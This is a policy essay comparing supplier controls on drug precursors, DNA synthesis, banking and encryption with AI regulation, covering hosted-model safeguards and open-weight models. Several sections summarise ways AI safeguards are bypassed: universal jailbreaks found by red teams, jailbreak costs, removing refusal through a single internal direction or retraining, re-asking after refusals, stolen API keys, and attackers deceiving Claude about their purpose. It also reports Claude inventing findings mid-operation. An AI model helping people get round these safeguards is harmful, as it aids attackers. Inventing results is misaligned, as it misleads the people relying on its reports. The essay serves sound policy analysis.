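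The market then recovered. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were nearly back to theirs within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime even during the shortage. The intervention kept many people out of hospital for a year or so, so it succeeded in delaying harm but not in preventing it.

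James Cunningham and colleagues produced a much larger set of results, covering 26 rules on drug ingredients in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They compared monthly figures after each rule with those predicted from the earlier trend, and usually checked that figures for other drugs had not changed at the same time. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews all twelve of their papers. Rules on American wholesalers generally coincided with large drops in harm. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 35% after a 1989 law and by 48% after a 1995 law. Four federal rules on retail sales had little or no effect.

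The contrast was similar in Mexico. After the authorities closed a single company in 2007 on suspicion of illegal imports, treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. After a near-total ban on the ingredients the following year, admissions fell by only 15% in Mexico and did not fall measurably in Texas, perhaps because there was little supply left for the ban to remove.

Giommoni reports effects lasting one to three years for the 1989 law and up to eight years for some later controls, but raises doubts about the research. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the field to an American street, yet in the studies, prices there changed as soon as a rule on cocaine-refining chemicals took effect. Colombia had also changed its drug strategy at about the time of one apparent success. Two Canadian rules seem to have made American methamphetamine purer, which is hard to explain.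 Giommoni considers the results for American methamphetamine in the 1990s convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia found similar results.

Later prices also cast some doubt on the claim of eight-year effects. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while average purity rose from 56% to 92%. By then Mexico had become the main supplier.

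Cold medicine contains the same ingredients as the bulk powder used to make methamphetamine, so producers turned to pharmacies when the powder became scarce. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy, and most of them also required identification. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare those that had acted with those that had not yet. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But the price did not rise, and workplace and hospital drug tests showed no significant change in use. Users had apparently switched to imports. Having fewer laboratories was still a benefit, because making the drug leaves toxic waste.

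GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that discoveries of laboratories and dump sites fell through 2007 but then rose again. Producers had found new methods, and some organised groups to go from shop to shop, with each person buying the permitted amount.

The Czech Republic tightened its rules on these medicines from 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, looked for abrupt changes in arrest and hospital figures between 2004 and 2016. They found no drop in methamphetamine arrests or poisonings, and more involvement by organised and foreign groups. Small "kitchen" producers had bought their medicine at local pharmacies, but organised groups could bring it in from neighbouring countries. The police also made drugs a higher priority in 2013, which probably raised the number of arrests, so the rules may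 have worked somewhat better than the arrest figures suggest. Still, a rule that removes amateurs can leave the market to professionals. That might be acceptable to someone worried mainly about amateurs, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about well-funded groups.

### Made-to-order DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist firms. A firm can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In Kraakman's terms, these firms are promising gatekeepers because they see exactly what the customer wants before making it.

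The obvious problem is that not all suppliers have agreed to screen. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose firms agree to screen, say they represent about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. A buyer who wants to avoid screening needs only one firm in the other 20%.

Screening has also performed badly in at least one demanding test. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had placed disguised orders for pieces of a pandemic virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them (about 95%) shipped. The calculation above assumed that sellers would refuse 95% of forbidden orders. Selling the virus pieces was legal, however, and turning them into a virus would take considerable skill, so the result doesn't show how easily someone could make a weapon.

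AI makes the task harder. Koonin warns that it can help design sequences that screening databases might not recognise. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers tested this with toxins that AI tools had redesigned. The screening programs missed many of them at first, but after an update they caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. That is encouraging, but every firm has to install such updates for them to help.

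American policy has relied more on conditions attached to buyers' federal funding than on a general duty for sellers. Under a 2024 White House framework, researchers with federal money were to buy only from firms that screen orders, but the framework did not cover buyers who paid privately. An executive order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it. In June 2026 Koonin still described international screening efforts as "nascent". Koonin noted that leading AI executives had signed an open letter asking for stricter regulation of DNA sequences, but that the letter did not address whether biosecurity rules should apply to AI firms.

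### Banks and criminal money

Anti-money-laundering law relies on banks to help stop almost every kind of profitable crime. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. People usually judge these rules by the share of criminal money that governments seize, and by that measure the rules perform very poorly. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion a year and that authorities seized or froze perhaps 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the European Union's police agency, put the share of criminal profits finally confiscated in the EU at 1.1% in 2016.

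These percentages are rough because nobody can observe the total. But even if the UN's estimate were ten times too high, the share would be only 2%.

A better objection is that seizure is a poor measure of what the rules do. If banks ask questions, criminals may have to pay a professional launderer, set up shell companies or keep their money in cash. A drug dealer who pays a launderer 10% of the takings loses fifty times as much as he would to an average seizure rate of 0.2%, and the fee does not appear in the seizure statistics. Bank records also help to convict people whose money the authorities never find. The rules could therefore be either useful or useless when the seizure rate is low. There is little direct evidence that they have reduced the crimes that produce the money.

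Ronald Pol, who studies money laundering, calculated in 2020 that complying with the rules against it cost more than a hundred times as much as the criminal money recovered. Much of the cost comes from checking honest people. Suppose that 10 in every million payments are criminal, and that a bank's software flags 95% of those along with 1% of the honest ones. For every million payments, the bank then gets about 10,000 false alarms and nine or ten real cases. Staff who see mostly false alarms may check them less carefully, or report everything to protect the bank and leave the police to find the real cases.

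DNA firms and AI companies face the same statistical problem whenever dangerous customers are rare. Seizing only a small share of criminal money might be tolerable, because ordinary crimes are numerous and each does limited harm, but stopping only a small share of attempts to cause a pandemic would not be.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classified encryption tools as munitions and strictly limited which ones companies could export, according to New America, a think tank. The aim was to keep strong encryption away from foreign governments and criminals.

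Exported software could use keys of at most 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a group of computers testing a billion keys a second could try them all in 18 minutes. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the same computers would need around 10²² years to try every 128-bit key.

The export controls on encryption bound American software companies, but a foreign buyer did not need an American company. Researchers had published the mathematics, and a competent programmer could turn it into working software. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad, where people could make more without going through an exporter.

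Ordinary users ended up with worse security. According to Freethink's *Governing AGI*, technology companies were unwilling to maintain separate American and international versions, so the weaker standard became the global default, even in the United States. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, but much software continued to support the weak keys. In 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using them.

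It is less clear that the controls held back business. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein disputes the idea that internet commerce could not have grown under them (cr.yp.to blog, 2024). Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force. Online shopping mostly used weak encryption, if it used any. One company's growth can't show how fast the industry would have grown without the rules, but it suggests that the main harm was to security. The controls may also have helped intelligence agencies by making ordinary foreign messages easier to read, but they were least effective against people who took the trouble to protect themselves.

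Freethink presents this history as a warning about AI, because lawmakers may again fail to foresee how companies will respond. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, July 2026), Sinofsky, who led products at Microsoft for decades, argues more broadly that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it, and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks.

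An episode in June 2026 supports part of the warning. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, so, as with encryption, a rule about foreigners changed what Americans could use. The restriction had eased by July, when *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Smith, the company's president, calling the policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

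But supplier rules also had an advantage in this episode that they lacked in the 1990s. Anthropic could withdraw two hosted models from everyone, which the encryption controls could not do with a program that someone had already copied.

### What AI has in common with the four cases

Whether rules on suppliers had lasting success or failed quickly depended largely on how many suppliers there were, what substitutes the buyer had, and whether one purchased item could be copied many times.

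| Control | Number of suppliers | Ease of substitution | Can the good be copied? | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug ingredients, wholesale | Few large ones | Hard at first, easier within months | No | Four months for price and about 18 for most harms in 1995; longer in some disputed studies |
| Drug ingredients, retail | Thousands of shops | Easy, through imports and group buying | No | A few years for laboratories; no clear effect on use |
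| DNA orders | Dozens of firms | Fairly easy if some firms don't screen | Yes, by a skilled laboratory | Unknown |
| Bank accounts | Thousands of banks | Moderate, through cash, shell companies and launderers | No | Continuing costs for criminals, but little measured effect on crime |
| Encryption software | Few large exporters, but many capable programmers | Easy | Yes, at almost no cost | Little against determined users; weak keys lingered until at least 2015 |

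Advanced AI chips are most like drug ingredients at the wholesale level, because few companies make them and a buyer can't copy them. But smugglers can move chips through other countries, much as Czech drug producers brought in medicine from neighbouring countries. Customers can also rent computing power under a false name or through a shell company, just as they can open a bank account. The resemblance to wholesale chemicals suggests that export controls could cause a real shortage for a while, especially if the buyer has no other source. It doesn't suggest that the shortage would be permanent, and a rival state has far more money and time to find substitutes than a drug gang.

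Hosted models are closer to DNA orders and bank accounts. The company sees each request, as a DNA firm does, and can follow a customer's behaviour over time, as a bank can. The chance of stopping a buyer is better than with banks because there are fewer providers. If five providers each refuse 95% of the time, all five refuse 77% of the time.

That figure is based on one attempt at each company, but a user who can reword a request has as many attempts as the provider allows. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, 20 attempts at one company are as likely to succeed as one attempt at each of 20 companies. A provider that closes the account after a few suspicious requests removes most of this advantage, unless the user can easily open another. The bank example shows the harm that closing accounts could do, because almost everyone who asks an AI model about viruses or computer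 security has a legitimate reason.

Published weights are most like encryption software, because nobody can recall the copies. Before publication the two are less alike, because an individual programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics but could not train a frontier model. Until the weights are published, a rule can therefore reach the few developers able to produce such a model. Timing matters more than it did for drugs, because closing an AI company after publication would not cause a shortage of its model.

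## Do safeguards on hosted models stop skilled misusers?

A company that hosts a model handles every request, so a law can require it to act at several points between a customer signing up and committing a crime. Existing laws mostly let developers choose their safeguards, but a legislature could make any safeguard compulsory.

### What a law can require

The company can start by checking who the customer is. The big providers already tie each request to an account, though *Beyond Training* notes that this falls short of full know-your-customer checks, and that Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances. Identity checks deter casual misusers who don't want to be identified, but criminals can use someone else's identity, and a government can give its agents as many false identities as they need.

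The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal often ends a casual attempt, but a skilled misuser looks for a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. They make a jailbreak harder to find, because it has to get past both the model and the filters. They also block some honest security engineers and virologists. OpenAI deals with this partly by treating accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly.

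Monitoring a customer's activity over days or weeks can reveal an attack made up of requests that each look innocent, but it requires records. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of retention, while Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator who gets a tip four months after an attack may therefore have no logs to read. A law could set a minimum retention period, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. *Beyond Training* describes monitoring individual queries as legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting.

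When monitoring turns something up, the company can slow the account down, suspend it or ban it. It can also report the customer to the authorities, which is the only one of these measures that can reach the person as well as the account. The likely effects on three kinds of misuser are roughly these:

| Safeguard | Casual misuser | Skilled criminal | State-backed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Gives up or leaves a trail | Uses another person's identity | Has false identities ready |
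| Refusal training | Usually stopped | Delayed | Delayed briefly |
| Filters | Usually stopped | Needs hours or days of extra work | Needs extra work it can easily afford |
| Monitoring | Easy to spot | Sometimes caught, often after doing harm | Sometimes caught, often after doing harm |
| Account ban | Often the end of the attempt | An interruption | A short interruption |
| Report to authorities | A warning or arrest | Arrest, if police can identify and reach the person | Rarely an arrest, but victims get a warning |

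### One researcher's ratings

In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester tried to judge such measures systematically. The study covers 20 mechanisms, of which six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the records are true and seven enforce limits. Ansari worked from academic papers and the technical documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon. He rated each mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer of a model, the company that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it.

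At low capability, Ansari counts 13 mechanisms as adequate against a hostile user. The count falls to 6 at medium capability and 3 at high. Output filters are adequate only at low capability, while inspecting a model's written reasoning for signs of a jailbreak is adequate up to medium.

These ratings are judgements, and Ansari did not attack any system to test them. A second rater independently scored how ready seven of the mechanisms are for use and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the ratings of how well they hold up against adversaries. Ansari chose the lower rating when in doubt, which makes the results pessimistic. But where companies' versions differ, Ansari generally rated the best one, and rated some unfinished mechanisms as if companies had already built them into their products.

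The count of 13 also doesn't mean that safeguards stop 65% of weak attackers, because a mechanism is adequate if it does its own job, and some of those jobs are narrow. For example, cryptographic signing of an AI agent's actions holds up against users at every level. It prevents users from forging the record of what the agent did, but it would not stop them from asking for help with a weapon. Providers also use several safeguards at once, while the study rates them one at a time. The most useful result is therefore the decline from 13 to 3, which is at least consistent with what testers find when they attack real systems.

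Everything above assumes that the company running the model wants the safeguards to work. Against a state that runs a model on its own servers, Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate, three partial and none adequate.

### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a red team, a group that attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and records how long the search takes.

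AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that getting biological-misuse help from the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort. The time rose from 10 minutes to around 7 hours, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the red team's leader. But AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The gains were uneven across subjects and providers. According to the talk, one model took about five hours to break on biological requests but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Between providers, the time ranged from about half an hour to five hours. The talk attributes the improvement to companies' targeted investment, such as building separate filters, rather than to the models' growing ability. If safety depends on what a company spends, a law requiring safeguards can make the laggards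 spend more. Such a law would add little if models automatically became harder to misuse as they grew more capable.

Figures from 2026 suggest that strong protection has spread beyond biology, but they concern different models, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in which a jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including those where the model acted as an agent over several steps. The red team's posts up to late November 2026 contain no newer comparison like the 40-fold one.

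Expert hours may also be becoming outdated as a measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, attackers will mainly spend money on computing and access, so the dollar cost of an attack will be more informative than the hours an expert needs.

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published estimates of what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested the models under identical conditions. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could spend $14,000 on either without finding a universal jailbreak.

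Even $14,000 is only 1.4% of the $1 million available to the small ransomware crew described earlier, and a state would hardly notice it. It may be enough to stop a lone opportunist, but an opportunist can choose the model that costs $300 if that model is good enough, just as a buyer of DNA can choose a firm that doesn't screen. This is a reason to prefer a binding minimum standard to letting each company set its own. FAR.AI has proposed one, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* stresses that it consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products. A company that objected would therefore find it hard to argue that the measures were impractical.

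Developers keep improving their defences, but a new release can also weaken them. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude any filters outside the model. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement about the next release that it had adjusted both models' refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A rule that requires testing would therefore need to cover each release, because a model that passes a safeguard test in September may have a weaker successor in November.

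A few hours of work is a modest obstacle for a professional. A real attacker faces more work than the testers did, because they must also avoid a ban while sending many suspicious-looking requests. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it or sell it to people who could never have found it, until the provider notices and fixes the weakness. Jailbreaks can therefore give casual misusers the same access as skilled ones, and the speed of the provider's repair may matter as much as the strength of the original defence.

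### What developers have caught

Developers' reports on misuse show how well safeguards work in real use. Several of the most detailed come from Anthropic. Its August 2025 report covered extortion, ransomware and employment fraud by North Korean operatives, according to The Day After AI's summary, *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025). In the extortion case, one criminal used Claude against at least 17 organisations.

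Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more capable adversary. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and had it try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude hampered the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities.

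Refusal training failed in this case, and monitoring worked, but only after some of the victims had lost data. Much the same happened in several of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026:

| Who | What they attempted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking group, apparently linked to the state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard | Spying on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Hundreds of gigabytes, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
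| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Stealing data and demanding payment | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, with millions of payment-card records |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Targeting about 50 organisations and hunting for unknown flaws in security products | Student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
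| One French-speaking activist | Attacking 42 political parties, media outlets and related targets | Internal access to at least 14 of them, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |
| A French advertising agency | Running about 70 fake news sites for paying clients | Almost no real audience |

The undergraduates and the lone activist matter most for the argument about skill. Anthropic concludes that skill no longer separates state hackers from individuals, because AI now does work that once needed a team. It reached a similar view after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, where the dangerous users stood out for how well they organised the AI's work. About two thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These findings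 complicate a scale like Ansari's, because someone may need little technical skill to carry out an intrusion once the model is helping. A safeguard that stops only people of low skill therefore has to stop them before they get that help.

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated detection and its own investigators. Outsiders prompted other discoveries, including that of a Russian-speaking operator who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Two groups that track Russia's Wagner organisation had tipped off the company. Claude had helped the operator with scripts and staff contracts but refused to name real people as militants, which was meant to make the security forces target them. The operator then attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. A refusal partway through an operation can therefore prevent the most harmful part without stopping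 the rest.

Fast attacks are a serious problem for monitoring. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the following week would come too late for that company, though it would protect later victims.

Stolen access is another weakness. A customer's software uses a model through a code called a key. For a month, the activist used only keys stolen from paying customers, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks. To the provider, the activity seemed to come from the key's owner, so stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have helped. A rule to address this would have to either cover customers as well, for instance by requiring them to protect their keys and report thefts, or require providers to look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model.

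Restricting access altogether seems to have worked better. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic also found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one case of distillation. The company says the extra safeguards on these models greatly reduce the help they give with harmful cyber activity. The safeguards may explain the lack of misuse, but attackers may also have had less opportunity to use the models, or may have used them undetected.

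No company can report the misuse it fails to detect. Anthropic's 832 bans for using Claude to hack could be 90% of the offending accounts or 9%, which would put the total at about 920 or more than 9,000. Anthropic also chose the September cases because they were notable, and it has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. The reports are good evidence that skilled and state-backed groups get past safeguards and that monitoring catches some of them, but they can't provide a success rate.

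But they do count against the strongest version of the claim that rules on companies are useless because adversaries ignore them. Spies and criminals who had other options still chose to work on servers where an American company could watch, interrupt and identify them. A law that required monitoring, record-keeping and prompt warnings to victims would take advantage of that choice, even if no safeguard kept them out.

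### How much might safeguards reduce biological risk?

Discovering misuse late is more tolerable when the result is stolen data than when it is an epidemic. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the September cases included biological research as well as cyberattacks. There is no record of AI-enabled epidemics from which to calculate the risk, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, to estimate it for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025).

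The experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% without a major advance in AI. It rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also required DNA firms to screen orders and customers, and AI developers kept such models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks.

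If each yearly figure stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be:

| Scenario | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No major advance in AI | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same AI, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

On these estimates, the two measures together remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds. The safeguards don't have to be perfect to do this, because an attacker would need to get useful help from a protected model, obtain the DNA despite screening and succeed in the laboratory, and failure at any stage would stop the attack. DNA screening may account for much of the reduction, so the 0.4% figure should not be credited to AI safeguards alone.

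Forecasts like these record what informed people believe, and they are useful for comparing policies because the same people judge each scenario. The direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact numbers. People find it hard to tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.1% chance, they have no series of past cases to check their estimates against, and a median hides wide disagreement. Most of the experts also wrongly expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. A follow-up test found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did. The 1.5% scenario was therefore closer to the present than most of them had thought.

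The experts' low estimate also depended on keeping capable models proprietary. If an equally capable model can be downloaded, DNA screening has to provide much more of the protection.

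## Do downloadable models put misuse beyond the law?

Safeguards on hosted models work because the developer controls the servers, but it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. After that it can't ban a user, fix a weakness for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Even if a court ordered every website to take the files down, copies on private drives would still work. This is the strongest argument that law can't stop misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the risk from publishing a model with dangerous abilities as "persistent and irreversible".

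Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model takes little work. Whoever runs the model can leave out the filters. Trained refusal is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but more training, on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, can undo it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) describes an even easier method. In 13 open-weight chat models, refusal depended on a single pattern of internal activity, and the models mostly stopped refusing when the researchers erased it.

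Testers often don't need these methods. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of its hacking tasks, AISI simply asked again a few times.

The law can still limit some misuse of published models through the companies that rent out the hardware to run them. The largest open-weight models have around 3 trillion parameters, which take up about three terabytes at one byte each, too much for an ordinary laptop. Most people who want to use one will probably rent it from a cloud company, and a supplier rule could require that company to check its customers and watch for attacks. But hosts operate in many countries, a state or a well-funded gang can buy its own machines, and smaller models, which need less hardware, keep improving.

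### How far behind are they?

How much this matters depends on what downloadable models can do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before the release of each model's weights a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a common index. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Several of the best-known open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

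Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
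| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model | 6–7 months |

The estimate of six months to a year that Zhang cites is therefore too long for general ability in 2026, though it still roughly fits some of the hacking results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, in which case the shorter figures understate the lag. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

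Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists four key releases between February and August 2026, three from Z.ai (GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) and one from Moonshot (Kimi K3). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States banned its own companies from publishing weights, the most capable downloadable models would still be available.

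### How fast one restricted ability spread

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It offered the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar abilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

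OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. In AISI's tests it passed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4 (Digital Watch reports all three scores). AISI also ran both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No earlier model had completed the attack, but Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

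A gap of 2.8 percentage points is too small to say which model was better, and AISI later got stronger results from a newer version of Mythos Preview. The simulated network also had no active defenders. More importantly, GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with its own safeguards, so its release added a second supplier of the ability but did not make it available to everyone.

Downloadable models took longer to develop strong cyberattack abilities. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's abilities shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. But in December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in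 June, on three new simulated networks with better security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

The abilities of Mythos 5 therefore took about five months to become downloadable, or about seven counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview. By then, newer models were more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, so if the lag stays at four to seven months,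 anyone will be able to download a model with that ability in the first half of 2027.

### Does restricting one model achieve much?

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (first version May 2026), Riegler, Schwall and colleagues use the GPT-5.5 result to argue that restricting a single model achieves less than policymakers suppose. They think a model's hacking ability depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools, breaks up the work and checks the results. In one experiment, they planted nine flaws in a small program. A harness built around a tiny model (1.2 billion parameters) found all nine in about four minutes on a consumer laptop. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts of the harness, the same model couldn't trigger any of the flaws and identified the right line of code for only two.

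The researchers had refined the harness over five versions on the same nine flaws, so the nine-out-of-nine result doesn't measure what small models can do. They acknowledge this and base their argument on the difference between the two results. They also cite AgentFlow, a separate project that found ten unknown flaws in a widely used web browser by using an open-weight model and an automated search for better harnesses. That took 192 processors and seven days, which is beyond a lone opportunist but well within a state's budget.

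Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions still give defenders time against particular attacks on particular products. But they think restricting Mythos gave them much less time against the general kind of ability that worried policymakers, because another company matched Mythos within weeks.

A second objection draws on Riegler and colleagues' own experiment. If a small model finds nothing without an expert's harness, then keeping frontier models away from unskilled people does protect against misuse by them. Riegler and colleagues reply that the policy is aimed at state-backed groups and organised criminals, who can build a harness, and that anyone can use one once its makers publish it. This is a reasonable answer for those groups, but they concede the point about everyone else. The experiment also used only one size of model, so it can't show how far a better model would make up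 for a worse harness.

Riegler and colleagues themselves call restriction "necessary but not sufficient", and the events of 2026 fit that description. Restricting Mythos alone did little to contain the ability once OpenAI sold something similar. But if every hosted model with that ability has safeguards, an attacker who can't get past them has to wait for an open-weight model that has it, which in this case took several more months. That favours a rule for all models above some level of ability over an order aimed at one company's product.

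### What a rule can do before release

The law has most influence over an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers before publishing the weights, which made possible the joint test described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot waited 12 days between these steps. A law could require such a delay and tests during it, and forbid publishing the weights if the model fails.

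The tests would have to include a version of the model with its refusals removed, since a determined misuser will have one. Even these tests could underestimate the model. Riegler and colleagues point out that a developer's test shows only the least a model can do, because someone with a better harness or more money may get more out of it. A company that discovers it has underestimated a hosted model can tighten the safeguards, but it can't do this once it has published the weights, so the limit for publishing them should probably leave a wider margin.

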